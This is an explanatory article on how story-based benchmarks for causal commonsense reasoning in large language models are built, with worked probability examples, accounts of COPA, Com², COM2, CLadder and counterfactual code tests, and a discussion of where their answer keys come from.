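# Benchmarks for causal commonsense reasoning in large language models: how story-based questions are built and validated

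## What causal commonsense questions ask, and why benchmarks use stories

Causal commonsense is everyday knowledge of what causes what, such as that a tipped bottle spills or a hard frost kills tender plants. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn a lot of this knowledge from their training text. To test how well a model can use it, researchers write benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with recorded answers. Benchmarks let them compare models with each other and with people.

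The Choice of Plausible Alternatives (COPA), a benchmark from 2011, provides a simple example. A man has broken his toe. Was the cause that he got a hole in his sock, or that he dropped a hammer on his foot? Gordon lists this among the sample questions in *Choice of Plausible Alternatives (COPA)*. An item is a question together with its options and answer key. The answer key is the option or options that the benchmark counts as correct, here the hammer. The sock is a distractor, a wrong option written to look plausible. A reader who only matched words by topic might well choose it, because socks and toes are related.

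The toe item concerns a single step from one cause to one effect. Many newer items concern what will happen if someone intervenes, or what would have happened if the past had been different. Those questions can have different answers even when they concern the same events.

### Three levels of causal question

The usual classification of causal questions comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Pearl (2018), in *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution*, describes three levels and ties them to seeing, doing and imagining. The lowest level is association, which concerns what we can infer from one observation about something else, such as whether customers who buy toothpaste also tend to buy floss. The second is intervention, an outside action that sets a variable and so cuts it off from its usual causes. Pearl writes this as do(X), and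 one example is a shop doubling its price. The top level is counterfactuals, which concern what would have happened had a past event been different, given what did happen, such as whether a headache would have gone away without the aspirin.

A short story shows how much the answers can differ. There is a frost (F) on 30% of nights. A warning goes out in the afternoon with probability 0.9 if there will be a frost that night, and 0.2 if there won't. A gardener covers the plants if and only if a warning goes out, and the plants die if there is a frost and they are uncovered.

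Suppose a neighbour sees one evening that the plants are uncovered. How likely are they to die? If the plants are uncovered, there was no warning. The probability of a frosty night with no warning is 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.03, and the probability of a mild night with no warning is 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56, so the plants are uncovered with probability 0.59. They die only if the night is frosty, so P(death | uncovered) = 0.03 / 0.59, or about 0.05. This is low because uncovered plants are a fairly good sign of a mild night.

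Now suppose the neighbour hides the covers, so the plants stay uncovered whatever the forecast. The fact that they are uncovered is no longer evidence about the weather. They die whenever there is a frost, and P(death | do(uncovered)) = 0.30.

Finally, if the gardener covered the plants one night and they lived, how likely is it that they would have died uncovered? The probability that a night is frosty and the plants are covered is 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27. The probability that it is mild and they are covered is 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14, so the plants are covered with a total probability of 0.41. Covered plants always live, so their survival adds no evidence about the weather. The probability that there was a frost that night is therefore 0.27 / 0.41, or about 0.66, and this is also the probability that the plants would have died uncovered, because a frost would have killed them.

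| Question about the garden | Written as | Steps needed | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The plants are bare tonight. Will they die? | P(death \| uncovered) | abduction, prediction | 0.05 |
| Someone keeps the plants bare. Will they die? | P(death \| do(uncovered)) | action, prediction | 0.30 |
| The covered plants lived. Would they have died bare? | P(death if uncovered \| covered, lived) | abduction, action, prediction | 0.66 |

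Taking the covers away would kill the plants with probability 0.66 on the 41% of nights when the gardener uses them. On the other 59% it would change nothing, so the risk stays at 0.05. The weighted average is 0.27 + 0.03 = 0.30, which matches the figure for the intervention.

*A Causal Framework for Decomposing Spurious Variations* (Plecko and Bareinboim, 2023) lays out the steps in the table for a structural causal model. Such a model is a set of equations that determine each variable's value from its causes, with probabilities for the background factors that the equations leave unexplained. Abduction means updating those probabilities given what happened. Action means replacing one equation with a constant, so "covered if warned" becomes "uncovered" and the other equations stay the same. Prediction means working out the result. The whole difference between 0.30 and 0.66 comes from abduction,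 because the covers are evidence that a frost was coming.

Pearl's levels also rank information. Records of only covers and deaths would give 0.05 but not 0.30, no matter how many years they covered. A gardener who tossed a coin each evening to decide whether to use the covers would find 0.30, but because the tosses are independent of the weather, their results alone could not give 0.66. *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) proves more generally that, for almost all structural causal models, data from one level do not determine the answers at higher levels.

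They also work through a medical case in which the levels lead to opposite recommendations. Physicians prescribe a drug mainly to patients with a symptom that develops only in people with natural resistance to the disease. The drug looks excellent because 74% of treated patients survive, compared with 32% of untreated patients. Yet 25% would survive if everyone had to take it, and 40% would survive if nobody could. Only about 2% of the untreated patients who died would have lived with the drug.

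English does not distinguish these questions very well. "If the plants are uncovered, will they die?" could be asked by the neighbour who looks over the fence or by the one who has hidden the covers, and the right answers differ by a factor of six. *METER* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026), which has questions at each of three levels for 4,145 short passages, also uses similar wording for different levels. One of its intervention templates begins "What will happen if", and one of its counterfactual templates begins "What would happen if", so the passage has to make clear whether the condition is a new action or a change to something that has already happened.

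Li and colleagues also changed the lowest level when they adapted Pearl's levels to prose. They define it as finding a cause or effect that the passage states or implies, perhaps with a word such as "because". This is already a causal question, whereas Pearl's lowest level needs no causal information. Gemini 3 Pro answered 93.5% of items correctly at their lowest level, 81.9% for interventions and 73.1% for counterfactuals. Five students answered the questions for a sample of 100 passages, and their accuracy fell much less, from 95.8% at the lowest level to 92.8% for interventions and 91.0% for counterfactuals.

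### Chains and graphs of events

Most everyday stories describe events in plain language, without equations or probabilities. The simplest way for a writer to arrange these events is in a causal chain, where each event supposedly causes the next. For example, cold air moves in, frost forms, the plants die, and the gardener buys new ones.

A single chain can't represent the garden example, because the cold air both brings the frost and prompts the warning that leads the gardener to cover the plants. A causal event graph can represent both effects. It is a directed graph whose nodes are events described in plain language and whose arrows mean "causes", and no path leads from an event back to itself. In *Com²*, Xiong, Ding and colleagues (2025) base most of their benchmark on such graphs, which they build up from chains of five events.

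The values 0.05 and 0.30 differ because of the fork in the garden's graph, where the weather influences both the covers and the danger to the plants. Seeing bare plants is therefore evidence about the weather, but bareness forced by a neighbour is not. The arrows show this, though they do not give the size of either number. A graph without equations or probabilities often does not determine which outcome is more likely, so whoever writes the answer key has to settle that in some other way.

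### Where the answer comes from

Causal questions also differ in what a person needs in order to answer them, and Li and colleagues distinguish three kinds.

Answering a commonsense question requires knowledge of the world. For example, one question asks whether a man fell unconscious because an assailant struck him on the head or because the assailant took his wallet. The reader has to know already that a blow to the head can knock someone out. A contextual question depends on a given text. If the question is why the band Godflesh missed the first concert of a 1991 tour, the reader can learn only from the accompanying passage that the reason was a problem with permits.

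The answer to a formal question depends only on the rules the question states. In one invented world, a husband sets the alarm with probability 77%, and the alarm rings with probability 76% if he sets it and 26% if he does not. Is the alarm more likely to ring than to stay silent? Yes, because the probability that it rings is 0.76 × 0.77 + 0.26 × 0.23, or about 0.645. How real husbands and alarms behave does not affect the answer. CLadder, a 2023 benchmark, consists of formal questions like this one.

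This division is separate from Pearl's levels. The alarm question is formal but requires only association, while the garden story with its probabilities is formal at all three levels. Without the probabilities, "the gardener forgot the covers and there was a hard frost; what happened to the plants?" becomes a commonsense question. If it follows a passage explaining that this gardener grows only a variety that survives frost, it becomes contextual, and its answer is reversed.

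Critics of commonsense items object that a model may simply remember the answer. Yang, Shirvaikar and colleagues (2024), in *A Critical Review of Causal Reasoning Benchmarks for Large Language Models*, surveyed 39 datasets and tasks and judged that many of them measure the retrieval of known facts. They regard commonsense knowledge as necessary but not sufficient for causal reasoning, and they acknowledge that people probably rely on accumulated experience too. Recall is therefore a problem only when a single remembered fact is enough to answer the question. Xiong and colleagues try to avoid this by asking about distant or unusual outcomes, which a model would have to work out by combining several familiar causal links.

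### From COPA to generated questions

COPA set the pattern for many later benchmarks. It has 1,000 items, half for development and half for testing. Each item has two options in random order, so guessing scores 50% on average. The task is to choose the more plausible option, so the other may also be possible.

Early methods for answering such items were statistical, and they already used stories. Gordon, Bejan and Sagae (2011), in *Commonsense Causal Reasoning Using Millions of Personal Stories*, collected personal stories from blogs and compared several ways of drawing causal information from them. The method that did best on questions about causes was very simple. It measured how much more often the words of the cause and the words of the effect appear together than their separate frequencies would predict, which is association in Pearl's sense.

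The questions themselves became stories in *Counterfactual Story Reasoning and Generation* (Qin, Bosselut and colleagues, 2019), which introduced TimeTravel, a set of 29,849 rewritten story endings. Crowd workers, people paid online for small tasks, wrote the original five-sentence stories. One worker then replaced the second sentence with one that contradicted it, and another changed the last three sentences as little as possible to make the story coherent again. In one example, Pierre's Halloween costume changes from a vampire to a werewolf, so a brown sweater now suits him better than a black cape.

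Qin and colleagues call the new sentence a counterfactual event but say it can also be viewed as an intervention, and their task has elements of both. In one story, Alec buys his daughter lettered blocks, and she makes words with them. In the altered version, he cannot afford blocks and makes some himself, and she still makes words. The rewriter learned what the girl likes to do from the original ending and kept it in the new one, much as the covers in the garden were evidence about the weather. A rewriter who saw only the new opening would have had no reason to mention words.

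Two benchmarks returned to multiple choice in 2022. One of them, *e-CARE* (Du, Ding and colleagues, 2022), has 21,324 two-option questions written by human annotators. The annotators started from a general statement, such as that copper conducts heat well, and wrote a cause and an effect that it explains, such as Tom holding a copper block in a fire and burning his fingers. They then wrote a wrong alternative as close as they could to the right one, but the two were not always close. Yang and colleagues point to an item about a man who analysed the composition of some soil, which offers "He discovered many elements" and "He did it" as the possible effects.

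The other benchmark, CRASS, is small and contains only counterfactual questions. According to *Causality for Large Language Models*, a survey by Wu, Kuang and colleagues (2024), it has 274 items, each with a premise, a change to that premise and three possible consequences, one of them correct. Models such as GPT-3 at first trailed people by more than 25%. In a later study that used CRASS, GPT-4 scored 92% on counterfactual questions.

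By then, language models could both write and answer items. Xiong and colleagues, five of whom had worked on e-CARE, used a version of ChatGPT to propose the events, link them into chains and write the questions for Com². Com² has only 3,754 items, far fewer than e-CARE, but the method produced longer chains, with five events instead of the one cause and one effect in an e-CARE item. Li and colleagues also had a model draft the questions and options for METER, which people then edited.

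Com² is easy to confuse with two other datasets that have similar names. COM2, from 2024, takes its questions from logical queries over a graph of commonsense facts. Com2Sense, from 2021, contains pairs of statements with nearly the same wording, and a model has to judge each statement true or false.

### What stories add, and what comes with them

A story gives the question writer room for several events. According to Yang and colleagues, story-based tasks require a model to follow a sequence, discard irrelevant or misleading details, and combine the remaining facts into a conclusion. Irrelevant details do mislead models. At METER's lowest level, 46% of the wrong options chosen by the model Gemini 3 Flash were statements that were true in the passage but had no causal link to the question. Li and colleagues give the example of a car crash in which the brakes failed, where the tempting wrong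 answer is that the car was driving on Main Street.

Stories are also practical because, as Qin and colleagues mention, people with no training in causal theory can understand them. For example, a crowd worker who has never seen the notation do(X) can still work out what Pierre should wear.

Invented settings make it harder for a model to answer from memory. Yang and colleagues describe tasks built on long mysteries that are unlikely to be in a model's training data, and others set in a fantasy universe where familiar facts may not hold. But the further a story departs from the real world, the less its answer key can rely on common knowledge. The story must then supply its own rules, which makes the question less a commonsense one and more a contextual or formal one.

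People also mostly tell events in the order they happened. Causes come before their effects, so a model that always names the earlier event as the cause will often be right without understanding why. Yang and colleagues found this problem in many of the datasets they reviewed, and they doubt that longer descriptions fix it. The rule fails in the garden story, where the warning comes in the afternoon and the frost at night, but the warning does not cause the frost. An item can show that a model relies on this rule only if its story includes an earlier event that causes nothing relevant, such as a dog barking next door an hour before the temperature drops.

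## Deciding what makes an answer correct

A benchmark score is the share of items on which a model's answer matches the key, so the score is only as valid as the key. When a person writes an item by hand, as with COPA, the key is that person's judgement, and others can check it by reading the two options. Builders who generate thousands of items usually take the key from another source, such as a language model's output, a graph of commonsense facts, a structural causal model or a computer program.

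### A language model's judgement

The easiest method is to ask a language model what would probably happen and count its answer as correct. Xiong and colleagues did this for Com². They acknowledge that commonsense tasks rarely have an answer everyone accepts, so they treat the most likely outcome as the "assumed truth". GPT-4o-mini, a small version of ChatGPT, writes the causal chains, and in the simplest type of question the last event in the chain counts as the correct answer.

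Suppose the first event is that a town closes its only bridge for a year. The model might continue the story with drivers taking a longer route, fewer people passing the shops near the bridge, the shops losing money, and some of them closing. The question is then, "What is the most likely long-term effect of closing the bridge?" The correct option is that some shops close.

This method works for any subject, and the items sound like questions people ask. Nobody has to supply probabilities, and a reader needs ordinary knowledge of the world to answer. But nobody has established that shops would close, rather than that someone would start a ferry service. A chain also becomes less likely to hold with each uncertain link. If each of the four links held with probability 0.8, independently of the others, all four would hold with probability 0.8⁴, or about 0.41. The answer marked correct could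 still be right, because it only has to be likelier than the distractors, and the shops might close for some other reason. But that comparison also depends on the model's judgement.

GPT-4o-mini did not always choose these keys when it took the test. It scored 83.2% on the simplest items in the main part of Com² and averaged 59.5% over all five types. It had the causal graphs when it wrote the items but not when it answered them, which could explain much of the gap. Some keys may also not be the most likely outcome, and the scores alone are not enough to tell these explanations apart. The people who later checked Com² also had the graphs, so their answers are only weak evidence that someone who saw only the question would choose the same option.

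### How far people agree

A model's judgement might be a reasonable substitute for human consensus if there were one. In *Plausibly Problematic Questions in Multiple-Choice Benchmarks for Commonsense Reasoning*, Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2024) compared human ratings with the answers marked correct in 250 items from Social IQa and CommonsenseQA, two benchmarks whose correct answers were chosen by people. They collected 5,000 ratings from 1 (impossible) to 5 (very likely). Each rater saw a question with only one of its options, so the other options could not influence the rating. In 22.4% of the items, the option with the highest average rating was not the one marked correct.

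In one of these items, Ash retakes a failed test and makes up for the failure, and the question is how Ash will feel. Raters gave "proud" an average score of 4.8, "relieved" 4.2 and "accomplished" 3.6, but "proud" is not the answer marked correct. All three answers are sensible, and the choice between them depends on what sort of person Ash is, which the item doesn't describe.

Palta and colleagues read all 56 such items and found that most had a visible fault, often an ambiguous question or an option that did not fit the question. Most of the other items they inspected had no such fault. Models did worse on the faulty items, averaging 53.8% on those from Social IQa against 84.1% on the rest. People's accuracy also fell, from 94.4% to 71.2%, so part of a benchmark's apparent difficulty may come from bad answer keys.

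People agree more when they can compare the options. When annotators saw a whole item and picked the best answer, the majority matched the answer key more than 87% of the time. This favours multiple choice, but the majority still did not match the key on up to about one item in eight. Agreement was lowest when the two most plausible options had similar ratings.

Disagreement among the people who label answers can change benchmark scores. In *A noise audit of human-labeled benchmarks for machine commonsense reasoning*, Kejriwal, Santos and colleagues (2024) collected labels from several people for the same questions, some in a laboratory and some online. The online task was simple, such as judging whether "He drinks milk" is plausible. Variation in the labels still shifted estimates of human performance by almost 10% in some cases, and estimates of ChatGPT's performance by more than 4%. When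 a model scores a few points below people, the gap may therefore be due to who supplied the labels.

The largest body of evidence comes from *A framework for quantifying individual and collective common sense* (Whiting and Watts, 2024). It used 4,407 statements and asked 2,046 people whether they agreed with the statements they were shown and whether they thought most others would. People agreed most about plainly worded facts of everyday physical life, and large groups had few beliefs in common. Only 12 of 21 people agreed that "eighty percent of success is showing up".

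Nguyen, Watts and Whiting (2026), in *A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models*, used the same data to compare people with 35 models. They scored each statement on how closely people agreed about it and how well they predicted each other's views. When they randomly split the people into two halves and scored the statements separately for each, the two sets of scores correlated at only 0.60, where 1 is a perfect match. The correlation with the human scores was 0.43 for the best models and 0.13 for GPT-4o, a larger version of the model behind Com². Many models gave probabilities close to 0 or 1 even for statements that divided people, so a model's confidence in an outcome is a poor guide to how many people would agree with it.

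These were single statements, and choosing the best of several options is easier. Still, the results suggest which model-written answer keys can be trusted. Few people would dispute that a tipped bottle spills. They are much more likely to disagree about whether shops will close a year after a bridge does, because that is a prediction about society that depends on a long chain of causes.

### An existing commonsense graph

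A builder can also start from facts that people have already recorded. In *Complex Reasoning over Logical Queries on Commonsense Knowledge Graphs*, Fang, Chen and colleagues (2024) built COM2, a near-namesake of Com², from facts in ATOMIC, a large graph of everyday knowledge. The graph's nodes are short phrases such as "PersonX gets tired of it", and each arrow between them has a label such as "effect", "intention" or "hindered by".

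One arrow gives a one-step question. For harder questions, Fang and colleagues search the graph for patterns of several arrows, which they call queries. One example starts from Ezra updating a resume and asks for the intention behind the intention. The answer is any node A for which there is some node B such that

intention(update resume, B) ∧ intention(B, A).

Here B could be "get a new job" and A "be financially independent". Getting a new job would be a good answer to a one-step question, but here the correct answer is one step further on. In another kind of query, the answer is the event that connects two others. For example, someone gets tired of something and then goes skydiving, and the connecting event is wanting to find new things to do.

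The knowledge graph ATOMIC has few two-step paths because the same event often appears under several wordings. Fang and colleagues merged nodes with nearly the same meaning, which raised the number of these paths from 7,382 to 405,492. They then scored every fact with Vera, a model that rates the plausibility of statements from 0 to 1, and dropped facts that scored below 0.5.

To make a question, the program picks an answer node and follows the arrows backwards to find the events for the question. It then follows the arrows forwards from those events to find any other correct answers, so that none of them is used as a distractor. Two distractors come from random parts of the graph and two from nodes close to the events in the question. Fixed rules produce the wording, and for some items ChatGPT adds a detail or two to join the events into a short story.

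This method lets anyone look up the facts behind an answer marked correct, but about 10% of ATOMIC's facts are wrong. If errors were independent, both facts in a two-fact question would be right 81% of the time, and all three in a three-fact question 73% of the time. Vera filters out some errors, but imprecisely. Of 40 facts that it scored around 0.5, Fang and colleagues judged 20 plausible.

The actual losses were much larger. Crowd workers who read the finished questions judged the graph's answer correct only 52.1% of the time. Wrong facts are very unlikely to explain all of these losses. ATOMIC records facts without context, and a generally true fact can be wrong for a particular story. For example, people do go skydiving to overcome a fear, but that explains little about someone who went out of boredom.

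Fang and colleagues had three workers judge the options for each of the 1,317 test questions, and the majority vote determined the correct answer. If no option was good enough, the correct answer became "None of the answers are correct". The workers' agreement was moderate, with a kappa of 0.445, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. The researchers settled the worst disagreements themselves.

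The answers to the roughly 782,000 training items came straight from the graph without being checked, but the items were still useful. A small model trained on them and on ATOMIC's single facts scored 63.8% on the test items, compared with a best score of 57.4% for GPT-4, which was given only eight worked examples. Errors that would make a test unreliable can be acceptable in training data, because a model learns from the general pattern of many examples.

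### A structural causal model

With a structural causal model, a benchmark builder can calculate the correct answer without relying on an opinion about the world. CLadder, for example, starts with a causal graph and a set of probabilities, calculates a yes-or-no answer by the rules of causal inference, and then replaces the variables with nouns from a short story, as in the question about the husband and his alarm clock.

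The usual objection to story-based questions is that a model can use prior knowledge to answer them. Its training data repeatedly says that setting an alarm makes it ring, so the model may take the direction of causation from that data instead of from the question. CLadder's questions include an instruction to imagine a self-contained hypothetical world, but Yang and colleagues point out that a model may not follow it. Builders could use letters instead of nouns, as the earlier benchmark Corr2Cause does, but Yang and colleagues object that people might also fail at causal puzzles about letters.

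Chen, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *CounterBench*, replaced the familiar nouns with invented names such as "Ziklo". A shortened version of one of their templates would read: Kelp causes Ziklo, and Kelp and Ziklo together cause Blim. Would Blim occur if Kelp did not? The equations behind it are

Ziklo = Kelp
Blim = Kelp AND Ziklo.

Setting Kelp to false makes Ziklo false and then Blim false, so the correct answer is "no". The 1,200 real items have between five and nine events each. "Yes" and "no" are equally common at every length, so a model that always gives the same answer scores 50%.

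Several models did that. Without special instructions, GPT-4o scored 52.8% and DeepSeek-V3 51.9%, and the best of the ten models, Gemini 1.5 Flash, scored 68.0%. Chen and colleagues then gave the models a fixed procedure: extract the graph, work out the background conditions, make the change, calculate forwards and check the result. GPT-4o's score rose to 89.4% and DeepSeek-V3's to 91.8%. All of these models date from 2024 or earlier. Two doctoral students with training in causal inference averaged 97.75% on 200 of the questions and took four hours.

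The same study offers some evidence on the objection to story words. Some CLadder stories agree with common sense and others contradict it. If models were relying on prior knowledge, they should do much worse on the second kind. Chen and colleagues tested two versions of Gemini 1.5 on CLadder's counterfactual questions and found similar accuracy on both kinds. This counts against the objection, but two models from one family can't settle it, and a stronger model might have more prior knowledge to rely on.

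A drawback of invented names is that many of the questions become close to exercises in logic, because replacing "causes" with "implies" would not change the answer.

An exact key also doesn't guarantee that an item tests the kind of reasoning it is labelled as testing. Chen and colleagues call all their questions counterfactual, but Vashishtha, Dai and colleagues (2025) disagree in *Executable Counterfactuals*. A counterfactual normally requires abduction, which means working out something unobserved. The Kelp item already gives every cause and rule, so the reader only has to make the change and calculate forwards, as with an intervention.

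### A program with a hidden value

Vashishtha and colleagues write questions that a reader can't answer without abduction. In one, an office orders catering trays for lunch at $68 each, with a 14% discount on the trays and an unknown service fee per tray. The bill for 6 trays is $353.88, and the reader must work out what it would have been for 11 trays, with everything else the same.

Six trays cost $408, or $350.88 after the discount. The remaining $3.00 must be the fee, which is $0.50 per tray. Eleven trays cost $748, or $643.28 after the discount, and the fee adds $5.50, for a total of $648.78. A program that contains the real fee computes the answer key, so no person or model has to decide which answer is correct.

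Each question has a twin that is identical except that it includes the fee. The twin has the same answer but needs no abduction. If a model gets the twin right and the original wrong, arithmetic is unlikely to be the problem.

Most of the questions are about short computer functions instead of stories. The prompt gives the model the code, one input and the resulting output, but not a second value, r, that the function also used. The model must give the output that a different input would have produced with the same r. Claude Sonnet 4 drafted the function templates, the researchers checked them by hand, and a program filled in the details.

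Sometimes what happened is consistent with several answers. For example, a small function of this type multiplies an input x by r, a whole number from 2 to 8, and returns the remainder after division by 6. If it returned 3 for x = 3, then r must be 3, 5 or 7, so for x = 2 it would have returned 0, 4 or 2 respectively. The answer key is the set {0, 2, 4}, and a model gets full credit only for listing all three. Com² has no equivalent for its single-answer items, so when two outcomes are equally likely, it still counts one of them as wrong.

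Accuracy was 25–40% lower on the counterfactual questions than on their twins, even for strong models of the time such as o4-mini and Claude Sonnet 4. On code problems, o4-mini gave exactly the right set for 76.2% of the simplest functions, but only 42.3% of those with three hidden values. GPT-4o's accuracy on story problems also fell, from 93.1% when the question gave the hidden value to 68.6% when it did not. Newer models may do better, but comparing their accuracy on the paired questions would still show whether a gap remains.

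Judging by their written reasoning, some models went wrong by trying every possible value of r one at a time, some by picking a value arbitrarily, and some by splitting the problem into unnecessary cases. Larger Qwen2.5 models calculated more accurately but were not consistently better at planning the abduction step. That finding depends on ratings by o4-mini, which acted as the judge.

Vashishtha and colleagues also tried to teach the skill to small models. They trained one group to imitate a stronger model's worked solutions, and the other with reinforcement learning that rewarded each exactly correct answer. Both methods used only functions built from if-else statements. The table shows the percentage of exactly correct answers for a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion parameters.

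| Type of function | Before training | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| If-else, as in training | 13.9 | 59.0 | 67.8 |
| Three hidden values | 17.9 | 23.3 | 36.3 |
| While loops | 3.3 | 2.1 | 8.1 |

Imitation helped mainly with functions like those in training. Reinforcement learning generalized better, including to story problems, although its score of 8.1% on while loops is still very low. The comparison was possible because a program can check any number of answers automatically. A reward based on another model's prediction of the most likely outcome would have trained the small model to match that prediction.

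In the story problems, the program guarantees the right answer only for the situation it represents. If the lunch question had not specified that the discount applies before the fee, the program would still have given $648.78, but a careful reader could have reached a different total.

### Choosing a source for a purpose

In real life, someone planning the lunch would probably ask a colleague whether eleven trays will go over budget, and the colleague would answer from experience of what caterers charge and tend to add to the bill. To make $648.78 the only correct answer, the item has to specify the price, the discount and the order of the calculation, and that nothing else changes. Each of these statements replaces something the colleague would have supplied from common sense, so an item generally becomes less like everyday commonsense reasoning as its answer becomes more certain.

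COM2's answers come from recorded facts, yet people still rejected almost half of them. A written source makes an answer easier to trace, but the answer is reliable only once someone has checked it against the finished question.

If a benchmark tests whether a model can predict everyday consequences, such as when a user asks for advice, the natural way to choose the correct answer is still a model's judgement, with human ratings as a filter. The builder could have people rate each option separately, as Palta and colleagues did, and keep only items where the keyed answer is rated clearly higher than the others. This is expensive, and it removes questions on which people reasonably differ. To test those questions, the builder needs a scoring method that accepts more than one answer, as WhatIfBench has.

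Taking answers from a commonsense graph suits large training sets, where some wrong answers do limited harm. The graph can also supply candidate questions for people to check. If a benchmark tests understanding of a particular text, its correct answers can come from the passage, as in METER.

A structural causal model is the better source of correct answers for testing whether a language model follows causal rules it has just read. Invented names prevent the language model from relying on memory, and a second set of questions with familiar nouns can show how much memory changes the result. Programs with hidden values are the best choice for testing counterfactual reasoning in Pearl's strict sense, because the builder can write pairs of matching questions in which only one requires abduction. A high score on either kind of test would not establish whether the language model can predict everyday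 effects, such as what happens to shops when a bridge closes.

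## Generating questions from causal chains: the Com² procedure

Xiong and colleagues wanted thousands of questions about distant effects, such as what happens to shops after a bridge closes. They used GPT-4o-mini to write the main part of their benchmark, Com²-main, in four steps. The model proposes events, extends each one into a causal chain, adds further chains to make a causal event graph, and turns the graph into a question. Com²-main has 2,500 items, 500 for each of five types: direct, decision, transition, intervention and counterfactual. The benchmark's other 1,254 items, Com²-hard, come from detective stories.

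Xiong and colleagues also published their prompts and a sample item of each type, so readers can compare the items with the instructions. Four of the five samples do not match the type they are supposed to represent.

### From a seed event to a chain

The process starts with CauseNet, a graph of causal claims. To build it, Heindorf, Scholten and colleagues (2020) began with a few familiar pairs, such as smoking and cancer, and looked for sentences that mention both halves of a pair. From those sentences they learned typical wordings, such as "leads to" and "caused by". They then searched about 733 million web pages for the same wordings and added further relations from Wikipedia. The graph has more than 11 million relations, with an estimated extraction precision of 83%.

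A relation in CauseNet means only that some web source claimed one thing may cause another. The nodes are words and short noun phrases, such as "global warming" or "lack of exercise". Heindorf and colleagues chose to leave out any conditions a cause requires to produce its effect.

Xiong and colleagues took only example events from CauseNet, not its causal links. They showed some of these events to GPT-4o-mini and prompted it to generate as many new ones as possible in the same pattern, in any area from mathematics to sport. Every causal link in Com²-main therefore comes from GPT-4o-mini, with no recorded fact to support it, unlike the links in COM2.

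The new events are either abstract or concrete. An abstract event, such as "human activity", belongs to no particular time or place, while a concrete event, such as the Normandy landings of 1944, really happened. Counterfactual questions start from concrete events, and the other four types start from abstract ones. The distinction isn't in the published prompt for this step, so GPT-4o-mini would have had to infer it from the examples.

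Next, the model extends each event into a chain of five events with four causal links. The bridge story is one such chain: the closure, the longer route, the missing passers-by, the lost money and the closed shops.

The prompt for the simplest chains also requires that the chain be common in real life, and that enough time pass between the events that users cannot infer the last one from the first alone. The second requirement is hard to reconcile with the finished question, because a later instruction keeps the middle events out of it, leaving the reader with only the first event. If nobody could infer the ending from that event, readers could answer only by comparing the options. Xiong and colleagues may have meant only that the answer should take more than one step. But a model that took the requirement literally would favour chains with surprising endings, which are seldom the most likely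 ones.

### Five types of graph

For a direct question, the graph is the chain itself. The question gives the first event and asks for a long-term effect, and the last event is the correct answer.

For a decision question, GPT-4o-mini writes two chains that start from the same event and both end badly, one much less likely than the other. In the bridge example, the likely chain ends with closed shops. In the unlikely one, ambulances have to take a detour, a patient reaches hospital too late and dies, and the family sues the town. The question is how to prevent such harm, and the correct answers are actions that break a link in one of the chains. A free ferry to the shops would keep customers coming, and an ambulance on each side of the river would avoid the detour. Only decision questions can have several correct answers.

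A transition question depends on a causal chain that fails as a whole even though each link is believable. *ReCo* (Xiong, Ding and colleagues, 2022) describes two ways this can happen. The first is scene drift, where A can cause B and B can cause C, but not in the same scene. For example, a video game can lead to a dispute, and a dispute can lead to a red card, but only when the dispute is on a football pitch.

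The second is the threshold effect, in which A causes B, but not enough of B to cause C. People swallow some salt water when they swim in the sea, and salt water can cause dehydration, but they swallow only tens of millilitres and dehydration takes hundreds. Com² uses the same story to illustrate its transition type, with better sleep as the correct long-term effect of a swim and dehydration as the distractor.

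A causal chain that starts with the bridge closing can have either fault. For scene drift, suppose the bridge closes, people complain, the shops refund them and change suppliers, and the shops end up selling better goods. People do complain about closed bridges, and shops do refund customers who complain about their goods, but shops don't give refunds for complaints about a bridge. For a threshold effect, suppose drivers take the longer route and burn more fuel, the country runs short, and the government rations petrol. One town's detours would never use enough fuel to cause a national shortage.

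Such faults are common when a program joins separate links into chains. In the ReCo study, Xiong and colleagues took 1,400 five-event chains from CauseNet and had three annotators mark the first link at which each chain broke. By the third link, 603 of these English chains (43%) had broken, as had 1,507 of 2,911 (52%) in a similar Chinese set. The annotators' agreement was fairly high (kappa 0.76 for English and 0.78 for Chinese).

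Missing conditions explain many of these breaks. If a graph records that disputes cause red cards but leaves out the football match, a program can attach that link to any dispute. GPT-4o-mini writes a whole chain at once with the first event in its context, so its chains may hold together better. Checking each link separately would still miss scene drift, because every link in such a chain passes on its own.

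An intervention question is about a less usual course of events. Xiong and colleagues argue that users often care more about such cases. They give the example of playing basketball, which normally strengthens the bones but could injure someone short of calcium. GPT-4o-mini writes a common chain and a less likely one from the same first event. It then adds to the question a new event that blocks the common chain but not the less likely one.

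In the bridge example, the new event could be a free ferry that lands beside the shops. Customers keep coming, so the shops don't lose money. In the less likely chain, commuters cross by boat, wait on the riverbank, and buy coffee there, so the riverside cafés hire more staff. The ferry doesn't prevent this, so the cafés hiring more staff becomes the correct answer.

This is looser than Pearl's definition of an intervention, though one diagram in the Com² paper does follow Pearl. In that diagram, pressure leads to smoking, smoking leads to lung cancer, and the intervention sets smoking to "no" however much pressure the person is under. A calcium deficiency, by contrast, is another fact about the player that nobody has set from outside.

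A counterfactual question needs a concrete event. Suppose a town called Elmford closed its bridge in 2019, and two shops had failed by the winter. GPT-4o-mini writes the causal chain from the closure to the failures, then a second chain that begins with the opposite event. In the second chain, the bridge stays open, drivers keep to their usual route, people keep passing the shops, the shops keep their customers, and both survive.

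The second chain is a new story, and the prompt has no instruction to carry over what can be inferred from the first. Towns seldom close their only bridge for a year unless something is wrong with it, so the closure is evidence that the bridge was unsafe, just as the gardener's covers were evidence of a frost. If Elmford had kept the bridge open, it might have collapsed, and the shops could have lost their customers for several years. Working this out would require abduction, which the Com² procedure doesn't include.

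The table gives a possible item of each type. The last column has the wrong option most likely to catch out a careless reader.

| Type | Question | Correct answer | Distractor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | A town closes its only bridge for a year. What is the most likely long-term effect? | Some shops near the bridge close | The shops near the bridge get busier |
| Decision | How can a town prevent serious harm while its only bridge is closed? | Run a free ferry to the shops; keep an ambulance on each bank | Repaint the bridge |
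| Transition | A town closes its only bridge for a year. What is the most likely long-term effect? | Some shops near the bridge close | The government rations petrol |
| Intervention | A town closes its only bridge for a year and runs a free ferry to the shops beside it. What is the most likely long-term effect? | Riverside cafés hire more staff | Some shops near the bridge close |
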